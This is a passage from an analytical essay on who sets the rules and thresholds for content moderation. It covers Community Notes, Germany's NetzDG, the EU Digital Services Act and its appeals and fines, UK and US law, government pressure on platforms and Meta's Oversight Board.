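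Authors have a limited way to contest a note. They can ask for another review, and Meta gives the note to different contributors. If those contributors agree that it isn't helpful, the note disappears. This is more than most appeals offer, because other users decide the outcome. But readers have no similar way to challenge the absence of a note.

By September 2025, about 70,000 contributors had written 15,000 notes, and about 6% of them had appeared, according to the Buenos Aires Times (2026). A year later, Meta announced that it had more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes, and that over 200 million Americans had seen a note in July. It began testing the system in 16 Latin American countries.

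Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, compares the 50,000 notes with the 49 million pieces of content that received a fact-checking label in the European Union in 2025. The comparison exaggerates the gap because Meta's software applied the label to every copy it found of a claim that fact-checkers had debunked, so one fact-check could produce thousands of labels. Meta can now extend a note to nearly identical posts too, but only if enough contributors agree. Mündges also asks what result would persuade Meta to keep its fact-checkers in Latin America, which is a stronger point because the company hasn't named one.

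Meta says its notes label twice as many posts a day as its American fact-checkers did. Mantzarlis found that the notes label different posts. Only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP had fact-checked carried a note, about a seventh of the rate on X. Meta replied that its system is newer and needs time.

For *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, Mantzarlis (2026) then collected 6,519 notes that appeared in the month before the midterm elections. About a quarter of them (1,669) concerned American politics. Some corrected politicians, whom Meta had not allowed its fact-checkers to check. But many of the notes offered opinions or unnecessary background instead of fact-checks, so approval from both camps evidently doesn't guarantee that a note corrects anything.

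Mantzarlis had to gather these notes from a data feed behind a page that shows about 40 recent ones. Meta has promised to publish data comparable to X's but hasn't yet done so. Researchers therefore can't see which notes failed, how concentrated the ratings are or whether five accounts have been working together.

### Who chose the rule

Companies, not contributors, chose to require agreement across camps. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that X determines how many divisive claims go uncorrected, partly through the threshold and partly through less visible settings such as the strength of regularisation. Contributors can't vote on changes to the threshold. If X lowered it from 0.40 to 0.25 in the simplified model, note A would appear. Readers would see more corrections that are true but divisive, and also more partisan ones.

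X's employees also decided to ask whether a note is helpful, to have volunteers answer, and to make a note the only consequence. The public supplies the individual judgements, and the company makes all the other value choices in the system. Meta has limited even discussion of these choices. When it asked its Oversight Board for advice on expanding the notes abroad, it appears to have excluded "product design or the operation of the Community Notes algorithm", judging by the request quoted in Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)*.

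The choice of a single scale of viewpoints matters more if companies use bridging for other decisions. In June 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025) relayed a report that X was testing a way to spotlight posts popular with people who normally disagree. Suppose a platform used the same method to decide whether to put a warning label on the photograph whose caption contains a reclaimed slur. Black users make up 10% of each political camp and all rate the label 0, while everyone else rates it 0.8. Both camps average 0.72, so i_n is 0.52 and the label appears. Bridging between left and right therefore protects the smaller political camp but not a minority spread across both.

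X's open data would make it fairly easy to give the public a say in the rule. Researchers could take a thousand past notes, work out which would have appeared at thresholds of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, and show the results to a randomly selected panel. Members could read the divisive notes that each setting would add, including the bad ones, and decide how many partisan notes they would accept in order to show readers a true one about a vote count. X would still have to agree to adopt the panel's choice.

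## What law and outside review bodies have changed

X can lawfully ignore a panel that wants a different threshold for Community Notes, but not a statute. Democracies ordinarily overrule companies through legislation, and Germany, the European Union and Britain have all passed laws on content moderation. These laws have given users explanations and appeals that companies rarely offered before. They have done much less to reduce companies' control over the balance between wrongful removals and missed violations.

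### Germany's early law

In 2017 the German parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG. It covered social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany, and applied to posts that broke any of about twenty existing criminal laws, such as the one against incitement to hatred. After a complaint, a network had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours and most other unlawful posts within seven days. A network that systematically failed to comply could be fined up to €50 million.

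Supporters argued that the law was more legitimate than Facebook's rulebook because elected legislators had defined the crimes. Critics, including David Kaye, then the United Nations' expert on free expression, objected that companies would do the work of judges in a hurry and without hearing from the author. The critics had an example within days of the law taking full effect, when Twitter blocked the satirical magazine Titanic for parodying a politician from the far-right AfD party.

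The penalties also encouraged removal, since the government could fine a network for leaving unlawful posts up but not for removing lawful ones. Suppose a company considers the two errors equally bad and therefore removes any post that its classifier rates at least 50% likely to be unlawful. If the risk of a fine makes a missed violation four times as bad for the company as a wrongful removal, its best threshold falls to 20%, a number legislators never voted on. The actual pressure was probably weaker, because the law punished systematic failure rather than single mistakes.

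According to their first reports, YouTube removed only about 27% of the items reported under the law in the first half of 2018, and Twitter about 11%. The reports don't show how many of the removed posts were unlawful. Facebook checked complaints against its own rules first and considered German law only if a post passed, so the company's rules still decided many cases.

Other governments noticed the law too. Reporters Without Borders described a Russian bill of July 2017 as a copy of it. A duty to remove unlawful posts quickly is far more dangerous in a country where criticizing the government is illegal and the courts won't protect critics.

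### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024 and replaced most of NetzDG. It mainly regulates how platforms make and explain their decisions, rather than setting deadlines for removing posts.

| Duty | What people gain | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for each decision | The author learns which rule the platform applied and whether software was involved | The wording of the rule, if the post is lawful |
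| Public database of reasons | Anyone can count decisions by platform, category and use of automation | Scores and thresholds, which the database doesn't record |
| Internal appeals | Software alone may not decide the appeal | The standard the reviewer applies |
| Outside dispute bodies | An independent second opinion | Whether to follow that opinion |
| Yearly assessments of systemic risk | Auditors and the European Commission can examine the effects of moderation on rights and safety | The first judgement about which risks matter |
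| Access to data | Approved researchers can test the company's account of itself | What to do about their findings |

Only the largest services must carry out risk assessments and give researchers access to data. According to EU Law Analysis (2026), a legal blog, these are services that 10% of the EU's population visits each month, and nearly half of the companies listed as running them are not American.

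Suppose the woman who captioned a photograph of her friends with a reclaimed slur lives in Paris. If Instagram removes the photograph, it has to tell her why, and she can appeal to Instagram and then to an outside body. She would be better off than under Germany's original NetzDG, which gave users no such appeal. But if her caption did break Instagram's rule on slurs, none of these steps would require Instagram to improve the rule.

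The reasons companies give often lack detail. The Act asks them to be as precise and specific "as reasonably possible", but *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out that there is no official benchmark for this, so companies decide how much detail to give. For the public database, they choose one of seventeen broad categories, three of which are catch-alls. Most of the explanations they submit cite a breach of the company's terms and little else.

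*Record Sufficiency* (2026) examined one real entry from each of 25 platforms. Every published entry names the platform, shows whether the decision was automated, and has a required field for the facts behind it. The paper does not fault the database for its omissions, since its purpose is transparency on a huge scale and it has to exclude personal data. Researchers can use it to study trends, as *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) does for moderation during an election, but not to work out the software's confidence level before it acted.

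A platform can automate most of its actions of a given kind. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them (roughly 53 million) automatically, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). The figures don't show how many AI-generated videos TikTok missed or how many real ones it labelled by mistake.

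### Appeals and reversals

Users have made heavy use of their new right to appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' own systems. The platforms reversed 30% of these, or nearly 50 million decisions about posts or accounts.

Human review on this scale is affordable. If a reviewer spent one minute on each appeal, 165 million appeals over two years would require about 780 full-time staff across all platforms. Even at five minutes each, they would require about 3,900. The Act doesn't set a minimum review time, so a company could comply by having a person glance at the software's recommendation and approve it.

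Users who lose can turn to a certified dispute body, and so can people who reported a post that the platform left up. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, started with a grant from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board. Its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) reports 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026. Where its staff could see the content, they disagreed with the platform 74% of the time, up from 59% in its previous report. The Commission reports a rate of 52% for all the dispute bodies that handled cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025.

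These percentages are not error rates for moderation as a whole, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Under the lenient setting of the hypothetical platform, about 25% of removals are wrong. If authors were five times as likely to appeal a wrongful removal as a correct one, 62% of appeals would concern wrongful removals. Under the strict setting, the figure would be 92%. A high reversal rate is therefore good evidence that appeals are worth having, but it is of little help in deciding where to set a threshold.

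The rulings of dispute bodies don't bind platforms, and platforms can obstruct the process before it reaches a ruling. Appeals Centre Europe asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content that were no longer public and received two. It also knows little about how often platforms carry out its decisions. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which outside researchers completed in 2026, found similar problems. Platforms and dispute bodies disagree about which decisions are eligible, who should pay, how to exchange information and how platforms should tell users that they can go to a dispute body.

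On 30 November 2026, the European Commission announced that Meta had four months to make its reporting and complaint systems easier to use, and that its promises were now legally binding (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, considers the improvement superficial. Meta avoided a possible fine, and the problem of unjustified account suspensions remains.

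Appeals also test most decisions against company rules. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions under their own terms, not in response to reports of illegal content. Those terms also ban many illegal things, so the figure understates the law's influence, but platforms cited European law as the basis for only about 1% of decisions.

### Risk assessments and fines

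The yearly risk assessments come closest to addressing how a moderation system is designed. The largest platforms must assess how their software contributes to harms such as the spread of illegal content and how it affects free expression, then reduce the risks they find. An independent auditor checks their work. In principle, an assessment could show that a threshold wrongly silences speakers of one language, and the company would have to respond.

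Companies have so far had a lot of freedom in choosing which risks they look for. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes how X users got the chatbot Grok to produce at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. X had not assessed Grok as a risk in three annual reports, one of which classed the spread of such material as a "low risk item". Scott and Jahangir found that X's 2026 report discusses AI-made intimate images, but mainly as a danger from tools outside X. They stress that the documents don't establish whether users are safe.

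Auditors can be stricter than the companies that pay them. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would threaten adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites. Its auditor rejected this reasoning and judged it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. The trade-off Pornhub described is real, so the auditor was challenging how the company balanced competing interests, not just its paperwork.

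By July 2026 the Commission had imposed three fines under the Act: €120 million on X in December 2025, €200 million on Temu in May 2026 and €550 million on AliExpress in July (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*). Temu and AliExpress are shopping sites, and the Commission fined AliExpress for its handling of illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products.

The fine on X also had little to do with which posts stay up. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three grounds: X sold users a misleading blue checkmark, kept an advertising archive that outsiders couldn't search properly, and obstructed researchers who wanted public data. X appealed in February. ADF International (2026), a legal group that supports the appeal and calls the Act a censorship law, says X's case rests on due process and bias by the prosecutor.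 In July, with the appeal pending, the Commission accepted X's plan for fixing the problems. An official welcomed the plan as an important step, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). Novinky.cz's *Brusel přitvrzuje vůči síti X* reports that X got half a year to carry it out.

Other cases go further into how platforms work. Sarah K's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026), written for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, cites the Commission's preliminary findings on autoplay, endless scrolling and personalised recommendations at TikTok and Meta. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the European Commission accuses Meta of failing to protect people from scam advertisements, although the company had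 identified the risk in four annual reports. The Commission suggests checking advertisers' identities, training reviewers better and detecting scams earlier. It doesn't say how many honest advertisers Meta may block by mistake to stop one scam, so Meta would still choose that number. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

### Why the Act leaves the trade-offs to companies

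The Act's drafters did this on purpose. The explanatory memorandum to the Commission's 2020 proposal recorded broad agreement among those consulted that the Act should not define harmful but lawful content or require its removal, because of the danger to free expression. EU countries also disagree about what should be a crime, so a law that defined hate speech in detail for all 27 would have been hard to pass, and it would have given a central authority great power over speech. The Act also bars governments from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor everything users post.

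This restraint has a drawback. In April 2026 the European Commission accused Meta of letting children under 13 use its services, contrary to Meta's own terms, and explained that the Act "requires platforms to enforce their own rules" (European Commission, 2026). This works well for child safety because Meta's rule is sensible. On other issues, a company can often comply by changing the rule. If Instagram allowed insults, for example, leaving them up would no longer be a failure to enforce its rules.

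Although the Digital Services Act is mainly procedural, it also requires companies to respect users' fundamental rights when they apply their terms, and the largest platforms may have to change their moderation to reduce a risk. The European Commission could perhaps use these duties to press for a different moderation threshold, but it would do so in negotiations with a single company, with less public debate than a bill gets in parliament. The procedural approach protects people against a powerful regulator only if the regulator doesn't treat speech it dislikes as a "risk".

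### Britain's Online Safety Act

An early version of Britain's Online Safety Act would have made the biggest platforms address content considered "legal but harmful" to adults. The government dropped those duties in 2022 after complaints about free speech. The Act that passed in 2023 requires the biggest platforms to offer adults filters for some lawful material, such as content that promotes self-harm. Its duties on illegal content and on protecting children are stricter, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue.

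The Act comes unusually close to setting a threshold. A platform should treat a post as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that the elements of a crime are present and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed. Parliament openly chose this standard, which is lower than a criminal court's. But the standard isn't numerical, so one company could interpret it as a probability of 0.3 and another as 0.7. Ministers can also direct the regulator, Ofcom, to change its codes of practice in some circumstances, including for public safety, which gives elected politicians both a say and a way to interfere.

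### What American law allows

The US Constitution gives American legislators much less power over content moderation. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 to stop large platforms from removing certain political content or discriminating by viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards, and that a state may not interfere merely to achieve a better balance of opinions.

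A law forcing Facebook to adopt a citizens' panel's threshold for lawful speech would therefore probably fail in court. The judgment left open a question that matters more now than it did in 2024. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether a company makes an expressive choice if it tells an AI to remove "hateful" content and lets the model decide what that means. A company that uses written-policy moderation can answer that it wrote the policy, but that answer becomes weaker as the policy gets shorter and vaguer.

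Even disclosure laws may not survive in court. California required large platforms to report how they define categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that the requirement probably compelled companies to speak on controversial subjects, and the state later agreed not to enforce those parts of the law. This requirement is milder than much of what the Digital Services Act demands.

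A company that is protected as a speaker can also be held responsible for its speech. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court considered the case of a ten-year-old girl who died after copying a dangerous "challenge" that TikTok recommended to her. The court reasoned from *Moody* that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so the law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts did not cover them. If other courts agree, lawsuits might change companies' trade-offs where legislatures can't, although judges would assess the harm from missed violations more often than the harm from wrongful removals.

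In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two Republican-led states and five social media users complained that Biden administration officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled that they couldn't sue because they hadn't shown that officials, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused the removals or were likely to cause more. It did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. A month earlier, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, all nine justices had agreed that officials may not coerce a private company into punishing speech on their behalf. Users therefore have a right against such coercion, but it is hard to enforce when the coercion happens in private meetings.

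### Governments that press platforms

Officials from both major US parties have pressured platforms to remove content. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote to a congressional committee that senior Biden officials had repeatedly pressed Meta over COVID-19 posts, including humour and satire, though he accepted that the removals were Meta's own decisions. In October 2025, after the Trump administration's Justice Department contacted Meta, Facebook removed a group that shared sightings of immigration agents in Chicago. The attorney general announced the removal.

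Outside the United States, governments often have formal powers to restrict online content. Twitter restricted some accounts in Turkey on the eve of the 2023 election there. In India, X went to court to challenge an online portal that officials use to demand removals, and a court in the state of Karnataka dismissed the case in 2025. Brazilian Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes blocked X nationwide for more than five weeks in 2024 after it defied orders to suspend accounts and didn't appoint a legal representative. His defenders saw this as a court enforcing the law against a company that ignored it, while his critics pointed out that he had issued some of the orders in secret.

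These cases differ in how easily anyone could challenge the demand. X got a hearing in India, even though it lost. The members of the Chicago group had no order to appeal against, because Facebook had made the decision under its own rules. If a country's courts are independent, a published legal order is therefore usually less dangerous than an informal request by telephone. Publication helps less if the courts are not independent.

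Secrecy also leads people to suspect pressure where there may have been none. Instagram suspended a major account of the "No Kings" protest movement for several hours on 17 October 2026, during a push for early voting. Critics also accused Meta of boosting one candidate in Brazil's presidential election. McSherry (2026) reports in *Social Media When Elections Are Close* that Meta denied deliberate interference and blamed mistakes. This is plausible, since automated moderation makes many mistakes, but outsiders can't check it without records of what triggered the suspension and whether the same error affected other accounts.

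Since 2025 the American government has also tried to influence how Europe regulates platforms. Donald Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Less than three weeks after the fine on X, his administration barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate. On 24 September 2026, the US Department of Justice announced that the government had asked to join the case on X's side (*United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). A Commission spokesman replied that making such laws is the EU's "sovereign right" (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

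The accusation of censorship is a poor description of this fine, because X could have satisfied the Commission on all three grounds without removing any opinions. It better describes Breton's conduct. In August 2024, shortly before Elon Musk interviewed Trump on X, Breton published a letter reminding Musk of his duties under the Act and warning about harmful content. The Commission said Breton had sent the letter without his colleagues' agreement, and he left office the next month. The episode shows how a political official could use a procedural law to threaten a broadcast. An enforcement agency independent of the Commission's politicians would reduce that risk, though it wouldn't stop a foreign government from threatening tariffs.

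Vergnolle worries that American pressure will weaken enforcement even against sexual images of children, which almost nobody defends. Capture by the state can also mean that one government protects a favoured company from another country's law. Europeans elected the parliament that passed the Act, but they have no vote on the American trade policy that could weaken its enforcement.

### Meta's Oversight Board

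Meta created its own review body, the Oversight Board, before most of these laws took effect. The Board has taken cases since 2020 and has about twenty members, including lawyers, journalists and former politicians. Meta chose the first four co-chairs, who then selected the other founding members together with the company. The Board now proposes new members, and the trustees of a separate trust appoint them. Meta pays for the trust, but the trustees can't dismiss a member over a decision Meta dislikes. This arrangement protects members fairly well from the company but gives the public no part in choosing them.

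Users who have exhausted Meta's appeals can ask the Oversight Board to take their case, and Meta can also refer cases itself, but the Board takes only a tiny fraction. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must answer but may reject. By its fifth anniversary, the Board had decided roughly 200 cases and made more than 300 recommendations, and it counted about three quarters of the recommendations as implemented or in progress. "In progress" can describe very different degrees of completion, and a board that wants influence may avoid recommendations it expects Meta to reject.

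Some of the Oversight Board's work has changed the definitions in Meta's rules. In 2024 the Board advised Meta to stop removing nearly every use of the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", when it refers to people Meta considers dangerous. The word has several meanings, and Meta had said it accounted for more removals than any other single word or phrase. Meta largely accepted the advice. That opinion probably affected more posts than all of the Board's binding rulings combined.

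Meta can also change its rules without consulting the Board, as it did when it announced looser ones in January 2025. Three months later, the Board complained that Meta had acted hastily and outside its usual procedure, but Meta kept the main changes.

During 2026 the Board has turned to automation and AI. In June it raised "serious questions" about how Meta disables accounts, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board found that a deepfake Meta had left on Facebook contained hate speech against refugees, and ordered its removal. Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*, reports that the Board called Meta's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and asked the company to prioritize reports about AI content. The word "consistently"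 suggests that the Board's earlier advice had not worked.

### From a single case to a threshold

In 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted pictures showing symptoms of breast cancer, and Meta's software removed them as nudity, although the rules allowed such pictures. Meta restored the post and argued that the Oversight Board had nothing left to decide. The Board ruled anyway and recommended that Meta improve the software's ability to read text in images. In one month of 2023, after Meta made improvements, its systems sent human reviewers about 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed automatically.

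In another case, Meta added a cartoon criticising the Colombian police to a bank of forbidden images, and its software then removed every copy it found. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took the case. The earlier appeals had already shown the mistake, so a simple rule, such as reviewing any banked image after ten successful appeals, would have caught it much sooner than a board could.

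After the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, Meta lowered the score thresholds above which its software removed posts for violence, hate speech and similar violations. The Board learned of this while considering two videos, one showing the aftermath of a strike near a hospital in Gaza and the other showing a hostage being taken. It criticised the removal of newsworthy posts and disclosed that Meta had not restored the old thresholds by early December, but its binding orders covered only the two videos.

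A case can show that a threshold is bad, but not which threshold would be better. The Board would need a random sample of posts with different scores to judge that, including posts that Meta left up and nobody appealed. If scores are calibrated, about three quarters of posts scoring between 0.2 and 0.3 are innocent. A board that could read a few hundred of them, and compare the abuse Meta would miss by leaving the group up with the innocent speech it would spare, could give useful advice on whether to remove the group. Training data would need a similar audit, in which members could ask who labelled posts containing a reclaimed slur and whether people from the communities that use the word agreed with the labels.

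A review body could learn about a platform's general practices through individual disputes, as courts do. Some courts can also order a defendant to produce records. Meta's Oversight Board can ask for information, but Meta decides how much of its systems to reveal. EU dispute bodies could notice patterns across companies more easily than the Board, since they hear disputes about several platforms. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, hopes that its decisions can form a "heatmap" of risks that platforms should address. A law could require platforms to investigate a classifier whenever dispute bodies overturn enough of its decisions.

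### Proposals for automated decisions

In July 2026 York and McSherry published eight recommendations for companies and lawmakers. They want software to assist human moderators, not replace them, which would require Meta to reverse much of what it did this year. They want companies to disclose when they use automation, audit it for bias, hold outside vendors to the same standards and regularly assess how their decisions affect human rights. They also want users to be able to explain the context of a post on appeal, and a person to decide the appeal promptly.

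The audits may be the most valuable of these. According to leaked Meta documents cited by York and McSherry, the company's terrorism-detection software wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time, while its systems also missed much hate speech. Individual appeals would reveal such a failure only slowly. EFF therefore asks for special attention to languages with little training data, marginalised communities and conflict zones.

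The other two recommendations are that lawmakers should not require automated moderation, even indirectly, and should not dictate technical choices in order to favour or disfavour particular expression. *Automation in Moderation*, an earlier legal article, supports the first by arguing that such laws increase platforms' power over speech instead of curbing it. Experience with NetzDG also gives it some support, because a company that has to judge huge numbers of posts within 24 hours has an obvious reason to use software.

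The ban on dictating design is harder to combine with public control. It would rightly stop a government from ordering a lower threshold for its critics' posts. But every threshold disfavours some expression, so a strict reading would also stop a parliament from giving a citizens' panel power over the threshold for insults. The principles that York and McSherry build on allow automated removal only when there is "sufficiently high confidence" in its quality and accuracy. Under their proposals, the company would usually still decide what counts as sufficient.
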